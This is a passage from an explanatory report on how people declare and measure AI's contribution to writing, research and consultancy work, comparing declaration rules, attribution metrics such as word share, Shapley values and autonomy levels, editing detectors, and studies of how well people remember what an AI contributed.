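The finding about supervision is also awkward to turn into a rule, because people can overestimate how carefully they checked. Exempting closely checked work seems reasonable, and the European Union's AI Act does something similar for certain published text. But if lawyers need not declare AI use when they believe they checked carefully, their colleagues get no warning when that belief is overconfident.

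### Whether to exempt language editing

Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers and found that authors typically don't have to declare AI help with grammar, style or basic editing. They do have to declare AI-generated text, code, tables, figures and ideas. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, calls the exemption for copyediting the most widely accepted position.

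One good reason to exempt editing is that declarations about it make more useful ones harder to find. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 declarations from two conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Editing appeared in 96.5% of the ICLR declarations and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones. Synthetic data, which the survey respondents most wanted to hear about, appeared in 2.1% and 2.5% respectively. Some of that gap must reflect how much more often people use AI for editing, but a reader still has to get through many sentences about grammar to find the few about data. The exemption also lets authors who write in a second language avoid drawing attention to that.

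Gray objects that the exemption is hard to police, since it leaves authors to decide whether their AI use was only copyediting. One of the academics in Ahmetoglu's design sessions, an experienced editor, worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much more substantial help. Authors themselves may not know when the help has gone beyond copyediting. In *Noland*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT to improve the writing in his brief and received invented quotations.

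Acurio suggests a more practical test, which is whether the tool produces text that the writer keeps. A spell checker that flags errors usually needs no declaration. A chatbot that rephrases a paragraph does need one, because it has written a new paragraph, and machine translation mostly needs one for the same reason. Acurio is advising German students and has a service to sell them, but the test would suit a law firm. A lawyer who accepts or rejects corrections one at a time has seen each change, while one who pastes in a section and gets back a smoother version may not notice that a quotation has changed. The firm could exempt the first practice and require a declaration for the second.

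### Whether people must state that they used no AI

The University of Westminster requires a declaration only from students who use AI. Under such a rule, a missing declaration could mean that the writer used no AI or that they failed to declare it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found AI declarations in two of 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences, and one of those two stated that the authors had used no AI. Readers of the other 98 could not tell whether the authors had used it.

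If people must file a declaration even when they used no AI, a missing one is no longer ambiguous. A court clerk or journal assistant can notice that it is missing and request it without knowing anything about the work. The organisation also gets a signed statement that it can hold the signer to. According to Acurio, both Kassel students had signed that they worked without unauthorised help, and Acurio regards that signature as the real basis of the case against them. Schlotfeldt and Brelle put more weight on the unmarked AI text in their summary.

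The objections are that people can sign a false "no" as easily as a true one, and that it is getting harder to sign an unqualified "no" truthfully. One participant in Ahmetoglu's study began the form believing that no declaration was necessary, then realised partway through that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers might count as AI assistance.

People can answer narrower questions more reliably. Nearly half of the ICLR declarations mention tasks for which the authors did not use AI, although the survey respondents considered this the least necessary detail. Mohapatra and Pruthi include such denials in their template only for the mandatory tasks, which is a sensible compromise. If a message to a patient states "No AI wrote or changed the dose", the doctor can check that claim before signing and a pharmacist can use it. "No AI was used" covers everything from the spell checker to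 the prescription, and a tired doctor may tick it without thinking.

### Free text or fixed questions

An empty box lets people describe uses that the form's designers did not anticipate, but many fill it with something generic. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same declaration, word for word, in 95 different ICLR submissions. It is quite thorough. It describes help with rephrasing and grammar, denies that AI took part in the ideas or methods, and accepts full responsibility. The submissions did not share authors, and a leading AI detector flagged the text as machine-written. The declaration may be true of all 95 papers, but a reader has no reason to think that any of the authors wrote it with their own paper in mind.

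A checklist alone doesn't fix this. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section in their own words, while EMNLP let them declare AI use in the paper or in a submission checklist, but the declarations had similar content. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR declarations and 2% of EMNLP declarations contained a statement doing so. At EMNLP, 91% of declarations were no longer than two sentences. The comparison is rough because the ICLR set includes rejected and withdrawn papers, while the EMNLP set has only accepted ones.

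More detailed questions seem to make a larger difference. DAISY, the form that Ahmetoglu and colleagues built, lists six kinds of work: coming up with ideas, coding, analysing data, drafting text, making figures or tables, and polishing the language. Authors choose a level of AI support for each and can add a note on what the AI did and where. Other fields cover the tools and their versions, the data the authors shared with them, and how people reviewed the results. The software then assembles a declaration that authors can edit.

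In a test of DAISY, 31 researchers each chose a paper they had helped to write. They first wrote a declaration unaided, then made another with DAISY. Ahmetoglu and colleagues gave each declaration a point for each of six elements: the tool, its version, where it was used, its purpose, the extent of its use and a statement of responsibility. The average score was 1.90 for unaided declarations, 4.42 for DAISY's automatic text and 4.19 after the researchers edited that text. The share of declarations that said where AI was used rose from 16% unaided to 81% with the automatic text, and the share that gave the extent of its use rose from 13% to 74%. Most researchers had already given the purpose without help, so that share barely changed.

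Even in the unaided round, participants started writing just after reading a definition that told them to include the tool, version, purpose and location and to accept responsibility. Most still left out several of these. A separate field for each item apparently worked better than an instruction listing them all.

The authors didn't seem to resent the questions. On average, they rated their comfort with submitting the declaration 6.68 out of 10 for their own version and 8.00 for the edited DAISY version, though the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 31 preferred the edited version, nine preferred their own and seven preferred the automatic text, which one participant thought sounded "like a robot".

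Some of the improvement would have happened with almost any form, because DAISY asks for the same elements that earn points. Everyone also used DAISY second, after attempting the same task without it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and explain that they fixed the order because people who had already seen the form's questions could not have written an unaided declaration.

A complete declaration can still be wrong, and nobody compared these declarations with logs of what the authors had done. One participant first wrote that ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had helped with grammar. Using DAISY, the same person declared for the same paper that ChatGPT 5.2 had improved the language across most of the manuscript, rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The form may have reminded the author of uses that the first version left out, or led the author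 to overstate them, but the study can't show which.

The change of version is more worrying. DAISY's interface showed "ChatGPT 5.2" as an example of what to enter, and ten participants named that version. Ahmetoglu and colleagues accept that the example may have shown people how specific to be. It may also have given some an answer to copy. A declaration gets the same point for a wrong version number as for a right one, but anyone using the wrong number to trace a faulty model would end up at the wrong papers.

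Fixed categories can also hide uses of AI that the designer forgot to include. DAISY had no category for searching or summarising literature. Three participants added it when they edited their text, and there is no way to know how many others used AI for this but didn't think to say so. A form for consequential work should therefore have a separate question for each fact the next reader needs, leave the version field blank, and end with an open box for everything else.

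### A public statement or a private submission field

A published declaration is available to anyone who needs it later, including readers the author never expected. But people are less candid when what they declare will be public. In the Oxford University Press survey, 44% of researchers worried that declaring AI use would make others think less of their work.

Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend declaring AI use both in the paper, for readers, and in a dedicated field of the submission system, where reviewers and conference organisers can see the tasks that must be declared. They also suggest hiding declarations of language help until the review is over. A reviewer who learns that an author used AI to translate the paper may infer that the author isn't a native English speaker and judge the paper more harshly.

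Private declarations can also protect the people who make them. If a conference's detector later wrongly flags a paper, the author can point to the declaration they filed before anyone accused them.

Universities sometimes combine a short signed statement with a fuller private account. In LMU's *Erklärung*, students confirm that they explained their use of AI tools in an attached reflection document and discussed it with their supervisor or lecturer. In that discussion, the supervisor or lecturer can ask about anything unclear, which the reader of a published declaration usually can't.

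Consequential work tends to reach more readers than an essay does. If a consultancy records AI use only on an internal form, neither the ministry that receives the report nor the agency that relies on it two years later will see that record. The firm can reasonably keep its prompts and early drafts private, but it has to include with the report the facts that a later reader needs to check it, such as which tables came from AI-written code and who tested that code.

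### One report under four rules

Suppose the consultancy's report is about road accidents. The consultant drafts it in German and has an AI translate it into English. A chatbot then suggests a better order for the chapters, which the consultant adopts. An AI also writes the code that calculates the accident rates in one chapter, while the consultant writes the rest of the code. The table shows what an honest consultant would declare under four of the rules above.

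| Rule | Translation | New chapter order | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, as at Universität Gießen | Yes, with tool and prompt | Yes, with tool and prompt | Yes, with tool and prompt |
| Significant use, as in Heaton | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Editing exempt, as at most publishers | Only if the consultant sees it as more than editing | No | Yes |
| Three tiers, as in Mohapatra and Pruthi | Recommended | Optional | Recommended |

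The any-use rule produces the longest record, but not necessarily the most useful one. The ministry would learn that the prompt was "translate this into English", but not whether anyone compared the translation with the German. Where editing is exempt, a consultant who counts translation as language editing would declare only the code, and a mistranslated road-safety standard would reach the ministry with no warning that AI had translated it.

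The three-tier template could produce the most misleading record. None of the three uses is on its mandatory list, so the consultant could follow the rule by declaring only that AI generated no synthetic data, developed no theoretical models and proposed no hypotheses. That would be true, but an official could easily conclude that the consultant hadn't used AI. A more forthcoming consultant would mention the translation and the code and describe how somebody had tested them, and that record would give the ministry a better basis for checking than any of the other three.

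If four consultancies did identical work and each followed a different one of these rules, the ministry could receive declarations listing three AI uses, two, one and none. An official could not use these declarations to rank the firms by their reliance on AI, because the differences would come only from the rules.

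## Stating how much the AI did

To compare the four consultancies, the ministry could ask each for a percentage instead of a list of uses. The consultants would then need to know what the percentage measures. Suppose one of them works with an AI on a 1,000-word summary of the road-accident report for the minister. The AI writes 850 of the words in the final text and the consultant writes 150. A panel of road engineers gives the summary 9 points out of 10. It would have given 6 to a summary by the consultant alone and 4 to one by the AI alone.

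| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving words | 850 ÷ 1,000 | 85% |
| Loss if the AI is removed | (9 − 6) ÷ 9 | 33% |
| Shapley value | ½ × (4 + 3) ÷ 9 | 39% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a consultancy could, without lying, report 33% to look hard-working or 85% to look modern.

### Counting words and edits

The share of surviving words is measured by comparing a saved copy of the AI's draft with the final text, counting the words that remain and dividing by the total. This works when the person and the AI wrote separate passages. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI editing, calls such texts "heterogeneous", as when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. A text is "homogeneous" if a person writes a paragraph and a model paraphrases it. The model may replace every word with a synonym, but each sentence still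 contains the person's ideas, so neither "human" nor "AI" correctly labels any single word.

The AI's share of that paragraph would nonetheless be 100% by word count. Its share would also be 100% for a report that a consultant researched and wrote in German before asking an AI to translate it. If the consultant instead reworded an AI's whole argument, the AI's share would be zero.

Edit distance measures how much the final text differs from the AI's draft. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0 and 1. If the consultant replaced 150 words of a 1,000-word draft one for one, the distance is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 0.15.

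Small edits can matter a great deal. Changing a speed limit from 50 to 30 takes one edit, and so does changing "big" to "large", while moving a paragraph to the top of the page can take hundreds. Edit distance also doesn't count checking. If a consultant spends a day comparing every figure in the draft with police records and finds them all correct, the edit distance is zero, the same as if the consultant had never read the draft. An official deciding how closely to check the summary would badly want to know which had happened.

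Comparing meanings instead of words solves the problem with synonyms. Thai and colleagues tried two ways. One converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculates how far apart the two lists are, using cosine distance. The other counts the share of phrases in the edited text that closely match a phrase in the original. Three people with long experience of AI writing then chose the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. With either measure added as a fourth judge, agreement was about 0.67, where 1 is perfect. But the phrase measure ignores deletions, so if an AI cut the only sentence about a dangerous junction, the summary would still count as unchanged.

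### Measuring the information a person supplied

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, try to measure how much of a text's information came from the person's prompt, whoever produced the words. They rely on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each successive token, meaning a word or part of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text *y*, and the less probable the text, the more information it contains:

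I(y) = −log p(y)

They then repeat the calculation with the person's input *x* in front of the model, which gives I(y|x) = −log p(y|x). If the input makes the text much easier to predict, it must have supplied much of the information. The human contribution is the fraction by which the total falls:

φ = [I(y) − I(y|x)] ÷ I(y)

Suppose the total for the minister's summary is 2,000 before the model receives the consultant's prompt and 500 afterwards. The prompt accounts for 1,500 of the 2,000, so the human contribution is 75%.

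To test the formula, Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents from less and less human input. The models polished a complete human text, or wrote from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The measured human contribution fell at each step, as it should. In logs of real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one for creative writing 16.14%.

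Human judges agreed with the formula's ranking in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs. This agreement is weaker support for the formula than it sounds, because the judges' instructions included the formula's definition of human contribution, and the sample excluded pairs with close scores.

The measure can mislead even when the prompt is available. For the same title, a longer article has a lower human share because the model has added more. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, also tends to lower the share, even though the person has done the same work. The formula counts everything in the prompt as human, so a consultant who pasted in a chapter by another AI and asked the model to polish it would presumably get a high score. It leaves out anything the consultant does after the model has answered, such as choosing between drafts or correcting a figure. Xie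 and colleagues warn that their measure of information should not be equated with creativity or originality.

Readers usually don't have the prompt, so Xie and colleagues also estimate the least a person must have contributed for a model to plausibly produce the text:

φ̂ = 1 − log(1/τ) ÷ s̄

Here s̄ is the average information per token. The term log(1/τ) is the most information per token they would expect to remain if the model had seen a suitable prompt. They set it at about 0.55 for Llama-3. A text that averages 2.2 gets a minimum of 75%, and one that averages 0.4 gets −37%. They interpret a negative result to mean that the text needed little or no human input.

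Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object that this estimate depends entirely on how predictable the wording is, so a change of style can alter it. They also think the comparison with a model that has seen nothing is too generous to the person, since even the laziest user tells the model what to write. Their own method, VOLM, compares a document with what a model would write from the task description alone:

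1. A model extracts a list of facts from the document and writes a new version from them.
2. The program calculates how probable that version would be if the model had seen only the task description, such as a headline.
3. The model also writes a comparison document from the task description, which goes through the same two steps.
4. The program deletes facts and repeats the process until a statistical test can no longer tell the two sets of results apart.

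The score, VOLM, is the fraction of facts that the program had to delete. If a summary contains 20 facts and the process stops with 6 left, VOLM is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. The median was also 0.7 for the 100 human-written news articles in the study, and 0.0 for articles that the model wrote from the headlines. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back barely affected the results. This is an advantage over counting words, because authors who use AI only to write in a second language keep the credit for their ideas.

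But the score depends on the model used to calculate it. Sharma and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and articles by a different model scored above zero even though no person had contributed anything new. A stronger model with access to police statistics could supply more of the consultant's facts itself, so the same summary would probably get a lower score.

A worse problem for consequential work is that Sharma and colleagues' measure scores improbable claims higher than probable ones, whether or not they are true. A wrong death toll may well be harder to predict from the headline than a correct speed limit, and so score higher. Sharma and colleagues say that "value" in their measure doesn't mean merit, and that nobody should use a score as proof of authorship or a reason to penalise someone.

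### Comparing quality with and without the AI

A minister probably cares less about where the information came from than about whether the AI made the summary better. Loss on removal measures this directly. It is the quality of the joint work minus the quality the person would have achieved alone, divided by the joint quality. In the example, removing the AI lowers the quality by 3 points out of 9, or 33%.

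The same calculation for the consultant gives (9 − 4) ÷ 9, or 56%. The two shares add up to only 89% because either party could have supplied the remaining point, so removing just one of them doesn't lose it. If the consultant alone would also have scored 9, the AI's share would be zero even though it wrote 850 of the words.

The shares can also add up to more than 100%. If the consultant alone would have scored 2 and the AI alone 1, removing the AI would reduce the quality by 78% and removing the consultant would reduce it by 89%. Most of the quality depended on both, so the calculation counts that part twice.

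In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that always divides the total exactly. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much the quality rises when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. For party *i* among *n* parties, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v is the quality the group achieves. Two parties can join in only two orders. If the AI goes first, it adds 4, raising quality from 0 to 4. If it joins after the consultant, it adds 3, raising quality from 6 to 9. Its average gain is 3.5, which is 39% of the total quality of 9. The consultant's gains are 6 and 5, which average 5.5, so the two shares add up to 9.

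Shapley's rule is also attractive because it gives equal shares to two parties that contribute equally to every group, and nothing to a party that never adds anything. But the result depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the ministry considers any summary scoring 3 points or fewer useless, and counts only the points above 3. The scores of 6, 4 and 9 become 3, 1 and 6. For the same summary, the AI's Shapley share falls from 39% to 33%, and its share by removal rises from 33% to 50%.

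The figures of 85%, 33% and 39% measure different things, so examining the summary more closely would not show which is the true one. The word count describes the text, removal describes what the ministry would lose without the AI, and Shapley's rule describes one fair way to divide credit. People have to choose a figure according to what they want to know.

Two of the three figures also rely on scores that nobody normally has. The consultant wrote only one summary, with the AI, so the 6 is a guess at what an unaided summary would have scored. Asking the consultant to write it again unaided wouldn't help much, because they have now read the AI's version. If the right score were between 5 and 7, the AI's share by removal would be between 44% and 22%.

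Anyone can run the model again to check the AI's score of 4, but somebody has to write the prompt, and a detailed prompt already contains some of the consultant's thinking. The next summary may also be better or worse. A randomised trial, like the one with Turkish school students, can estimate how well people do on average with and without AI, but it can't recover the missing scores for one particular document. With ten contributors instead of two, Shapley's formula would need a score for each of 1,023 possible teams.

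Word counts avoid these difficulties, but they can miss the most important contribution. Suppose the AI's draft recommended speed cameras, and the consultant's 150 words include the sentence "Most of the deaths happened on roads resurfaced last winter." Because of that sentence, the minister has the road surface inspected instead, and the panel gives the summary 9 points rather than 5. The sentence is ten words long, which is 1% of the text. If the AI had suggested it and the consultant had written the other 990 words, a declaration of "1% AI" would be accurate but wouldn't show that the claim the ministry most needs to check came from the AI.

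### Levels of autonomy

Instead of a percentage, a disclosure can give a level that describes who was in charge. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines five levels, L0 to L4, based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate the results. At L2, the AI does substantive parts of the research, but a person still has to verify and accept the work. "L2" is more useful to a reader than "39%" because the reader at least learns that somebody checked the work.

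Different scales use the same numbers for different things. On the six-level scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a level 2 system combines several scientific tasks and may propose hypotheses, but people repeatedly intervene. On the scale for running experiments in *ZGCM-1* (2026), which goes from L1 to L5, an L2 system launches experiments from fixed templates and follows preset rules for alerts and retries. A declaration of "level 2" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

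A single level for a whole project can also mislead. The consultant may have let an AI write and run the code for the accident rates, then written the recommendations unaided. Calling the report "level 2" would overstate the AI's role in the recommendations and perhaps understate it in the code. Averaging the levels doesn't help, because they are only ranks, and level 4 doesn't mean twice as much AI as level 2. *ZGCM-1* avoids some of this problem by defining its levels for a specific activity, and a consultancy could give one level for each chapter or task.

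Levels describe control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that they don't measure scientific merit, so a higher level is no reason to trust a report more or less.

### Estimating AI editing from the finished text

An official who receives only the finished summary does not have the AI draft, the prompt or the chat history. Several recent tools are meant to estimate how much AI edited a text from the text alone. If they worked well enough, the official would not need the author's own figure.

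Thai and colleagues built EditLens, a model that estimates how much AI has edited a text. They took human texts that predate ChatGPT, had three language models edit them using a collection of 303 instructions, and calculated how much each edited version differed from its original. They then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector.

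EditLens scores do partly track how much an AI has edited a text. On a separate collection of AI-polished texts, they had a correlation of 0.80 with Levenshtein distance, where 1 is perfect. When an AI edited the same text five times in a row, the average score rose each time. When human experts edited AI-written text, the score fell in 88.9% of cases. EditLens was somewhat worse at sorting unfamiliar material into human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Its average score on this task (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, which were missing from its training, and to 0.850 on text from an unfamiliar model.

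For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated and everything in between as edited. A score of 0.5 therefore places a text in the edited range; it doesn't mean that an AI wrote half of it. When Thai and colleagues tested nine of the editing commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores and "Summarize this" produced some of the highest. A consultant who asked Grammarly to shorten their own chapter could therefore get a high score even if every finding was theirs.

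Thai and colleagues deliberately ignored very small edits when training their detector. They counted a text as fully human if its cosine distance from the original was below 0.03, because nobody could reliably detect a corrected typo. An AI edit that changed one digit in an accident rate would probably fall below that limit too.

A single score also hides where the editing happened. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the scope of the editing, Q, from its intensity, M. Scope is the proportion of words that the AI affected, and intensity is how much it changed those words on average. The overall amount is their product:

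S = Q × M

S is 0.2 if an AI lightly changes 80% of the words (an intensity of 0.25), and also if it completely rewrites 20% of them (an intensity of 1). An official would want to skim all of the first summary, but read the rewritten fifth of the second very carefully.

MixDetect estimates both quantities for each word. It is better at finding edits than at judging their intensity. Given one edited and one unedited word, it gives the edited word the higher score about 88.5% of the time. But for words the AI had replaced, the correlation between estimated and actual intensity was only 0.384. Its overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens, but Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the EditLens data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

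MixDetect also cannot detect deletions, because it labels only the words that remain in the final text. Neither tool could show the minister's office that an AI had cut a warning from the consultant's draft.

Both tools deal with wording, but people often argue about whose ideas a text contains. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that the detector Pangram classified as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended the article as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gigot gave no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs.

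Their tool, IdeaLens, is designed to judge the ideas separately. It reduces a document to an outline of its claims, events and organisation, then classifies the outline as human or AI. In one experiment, AI models wrote documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents as AI when the models had only a topic, and 7% when they had a full human outline. Pangram still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. IdeaLens's rate fell most when the plans began to include content as well as structure, which fits the intuition that a person who supplies only headings hasn't supplied many ideas.

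In the reverse test, which was harder, seventeen computer scientists wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines without seeing the AI's own versions. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories and Pangram flagged 8%. In the stories IdeaLens missed, the writers had generally added new events or details to the outline.

IdeaLens is the most relevant of these tools for finding out who did the thinking, but it classifies where the ideas came from without estimating how much the AI contributed. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cleanly handle documents whose ideas came from both a person and an AI, and most disputed documents are probably like that. They also warn against using its predictions alone as conclusive evidence.

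A fuller answer requires the conversation itself. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) breaks a task into goals and requirements, then uses the whole conversation to trace whether the person or the AI introduced each one. In the road-accident example, this could show who first suggested looking at resurfaced roads, but only if the consultant has kept the chat.

### How mathematicians record AI contributions

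Mathematicians have had to face this problem early, because AI systems now produce entire proofs. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. The paper classifies Aletheia's results as primarily human, human-AI collaboration or essentially autonomous, and separately rates their novelty on five levels, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough.

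Keeping the scales apart stops readers from assuming that an autonomous result must be an important one. In their early 2026 paper, Feng and colleagues placed none of the results in the top two levels of novelty. Aletheia solved four open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help, but most of the open problems it solved were fairly elementary.

One of its papers shows how badly a word count can understate the AI's contribution. The paper calculates eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, and all of its mathematical content came from the AI. Human authors wrote the final version from Aletheia's output because they believe that only people can be accountable for a paper. Depending on how much they rewrote, the AI's share of the words could be quite small.

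Even "100% of the mathematics" needs some interpretation. Mathematicians had defined the eigenweights in earlier work, calculated some examples and failed to find a general formula. They then gave the general problem to Aletheia. "Without any human intervention" refers to the work done after people had found a question worth asking, which may have taken only a sentence or two to write down.

Feng and colleagues therefore supplement the grades with documentation. They propose "human-AI interaction cards" to record how people and the AI worked together, and they have published full transcripts of the prompts and outputs. A mathematician who doubts the grade "essentially autonomous" can read what people typed and decide whether it fits. The grade in effect points readers to a record of the process, which would still be useful if the community later changed the definitions.

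The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page that records AI work on the Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to Scientific American, the page showed that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was powerful literature search, in which the AI found already published solutions, so a reader who saw only the total might wrongly imagine 100 new proofs by AI.

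Deciding what kind of help the AI gave can take some investigation. Feng and colleagues left one solved problem out of their classification because it was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test for China's mathematics olympiad team. The AI's transcript alone might not have shown this, so a good record also requires a search for earlier solutions.

The comment threads on Bloom's website also show some of the checking. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how a mathematician named van Doorn posted progress he had made on a problem without using AI. Later that day Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. A percentage would leave out Tao's contribution, which added nothing to the proof but gave other readers a good reason to trust it.

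Most professions can't copy all of this. A proof is either valid or not, and strangers are willing to check it for free. A consultancy's AI chats may contain confidential data, and few people would volunteer to read them. But a consultancy can still separately state what the AI did, how much the result matters and who checked it.

### When a number is worth having

An organisation that wants to track its dependence on AI needs a number it can compare from year to year. Asking staff to estimate percentages won't provide one, because each person could choose a different measure. Each year, the consultancy could instead give a group of staff the same typical tasks, with a random half using AI and the other half working without it. Reviewers would score the results without knowing which were which. The difference between the two average scores is the loss from removing AI. This takes staff time,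 but it lets the consultancy measure the score without AI rather than guess it.

Someone judging a person's ability also wants a number, but they want the 6 rather than the 39%. A firm that wants to know how well a junior consultant can analyse accidents should watch them analyse some without AI, because that would be more informative than any estimate of the AI's share in their past reports.

A percentage adds little to a signed list of tasks and checks when someone needs to assign responsibility, trace a faulty model or decide how closely to check a document. A reader who sees a figure of 85% might decide to check the whole text carefully, but wouldn't know to look at the accident rates in particular.

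The researchers who build these measures seem to agree in practice, since neither of the two teams here gives a score for its own paper. Rajendhran and colleagues list the tasks they used AI for, including brainstorming and searching for literature, and state that coding agents wrote most of the experimental code. They say they reviewed and validated all the AI-assisted work. Sharma and colleagues state only that AI helped with formatting.

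The consultant could do the same for the minister in three sentences: "An AI drafted this summary from the full report. I used police records to add the finding about resurfaced roads. A colleague recalculated every accident rate, but nobody has checked the cost estimates." An adviser who reads that knows to check the cost estimates first.

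## Whether people can remember and judge what the AI did

The consultant's note to the minister included the sentence "I used police records to add the finding about resurfaced roads." The consultant may honestly believe this and still be wrong. Perhaps the chatbot first suggested looking at resurfaced roads ten days earlier, and the consultant then found the records and wrote the sentence. The finding is easy to remember, but remembering who suggested it requires source memory (memory of where an idea or sentence came from), which people who work with AI are often bad at.

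### Remembering a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remembered whether ideas and sentences were their own or a chatbot's. The participants were 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each person gave five ideas, a few words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half the problems they took their ideas from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, and for the other half they worked without it. They then produced a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half. When using the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it, so the researchers knew where each idea and sentence came from.

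About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
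|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People did worst when the AI supplied an idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They were right only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, because they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. Writing up an AI's idea in your own words is a very common way to work. A junior lawyer who gets an argument from ChatGPT and writes it up carefully could easily remember it a week later as their own.

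Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower in this condition than when people worked alone. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people forgot. Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points, from 92.4% to 37.7%. That is a fall from about 12 right answers for each wrong one (92.4 ÷ 7.6) to about 0.6 (37.7 ÷ 62.3). When the idea was the person's and the sentence was the AI's, the odds were 86% lower, but accuracy fell by only 28 points. When the AI supplied only the idea, the odds of correctly naming a sentence's source fell by 65%, but accuracy fell by only 12.5 points.

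According to the theory that Zindulka and colleagues use, people work out where a thought came from using details such as where they were, what they saw and how hard they had to think, rather than from a stored label. If those details are too faint, they go by how familiar the thought feels. Writing a sentence about an AI's idea takes some thought, which may later make the idea feel like the writer's own.

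The test may have made this mistake more likely, because it showed people the sentence and left them to recall the idea behind it. But someone filling in an AI-use declaration is in much the same position, rereading a report written in their own words and trying to remember who thought of each argument.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. When people recognised a sentence, they remembered the source of the idea about 39% of the time and the source of the wording about 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, tending to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with wording. Honest declarations could therefore overstate how much an AI helped with the language and understate how much it helped with the thinking.

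Asking people whether they are sure doesn't help much. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were slightly more confident when they were wrong. At the end, they estimated how many of their answers had been correct, and their estimates averaged 12% above the true number for ideas and 6% above it for sentences. A person who got 40 of the 60 items right for ideas would typically have guessed about 45. People who thought they had done well on ideas were hardly more likely to have done so.

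Remembering was in some ways harder in the experiment than in ordinary work, because participants couldn't look at their old chats and fewer than one in ten guessed that the second session would test their memory of what they had done. A consultant who expects to fill in a declaration may pay more attention. In other ways the experiment was easier. People usually rewrite AI text instead of pasting it, which probably makes its source even harder to remember. Many participants also said they had looked for signs of AI style, such as American spelling, so some of the correct answers about sentences may have come more from these clues than from memory. Nobody has yet tested how accuracy changes over a longer or shorter gap, although a journal or court may ask about AI use months after the work is finished.

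### Knowing how one uses AI in general

Most declarations ask what the writer used AI for. People can be wrong about this too, although it seems an easier question. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared what 52 people in the United States reported about their AI use with their saved ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained about 140,000 messages dating back to December 2022.

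The study is about personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. An AI model sorted the relevant messages into eight roles. In four, the user hands over the judgement, for example by asking the AI to make a decision. In the other four, the user asks for help in reaching their own judgement, such as a list of options. Before seeing the results, participants ranked the roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Guessing at random would have given six or seven correct answers.

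Most of the errors made people seem less reliant on the AI than they were. When handing over a particular kind of judgement was among a person's three most common uses in the logs, the person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out in 48% of cases, compared with 17% for the more independent uses. As a group, participants put asking the AI to decide for them in fourth place, but it came first in the logs. One of them wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

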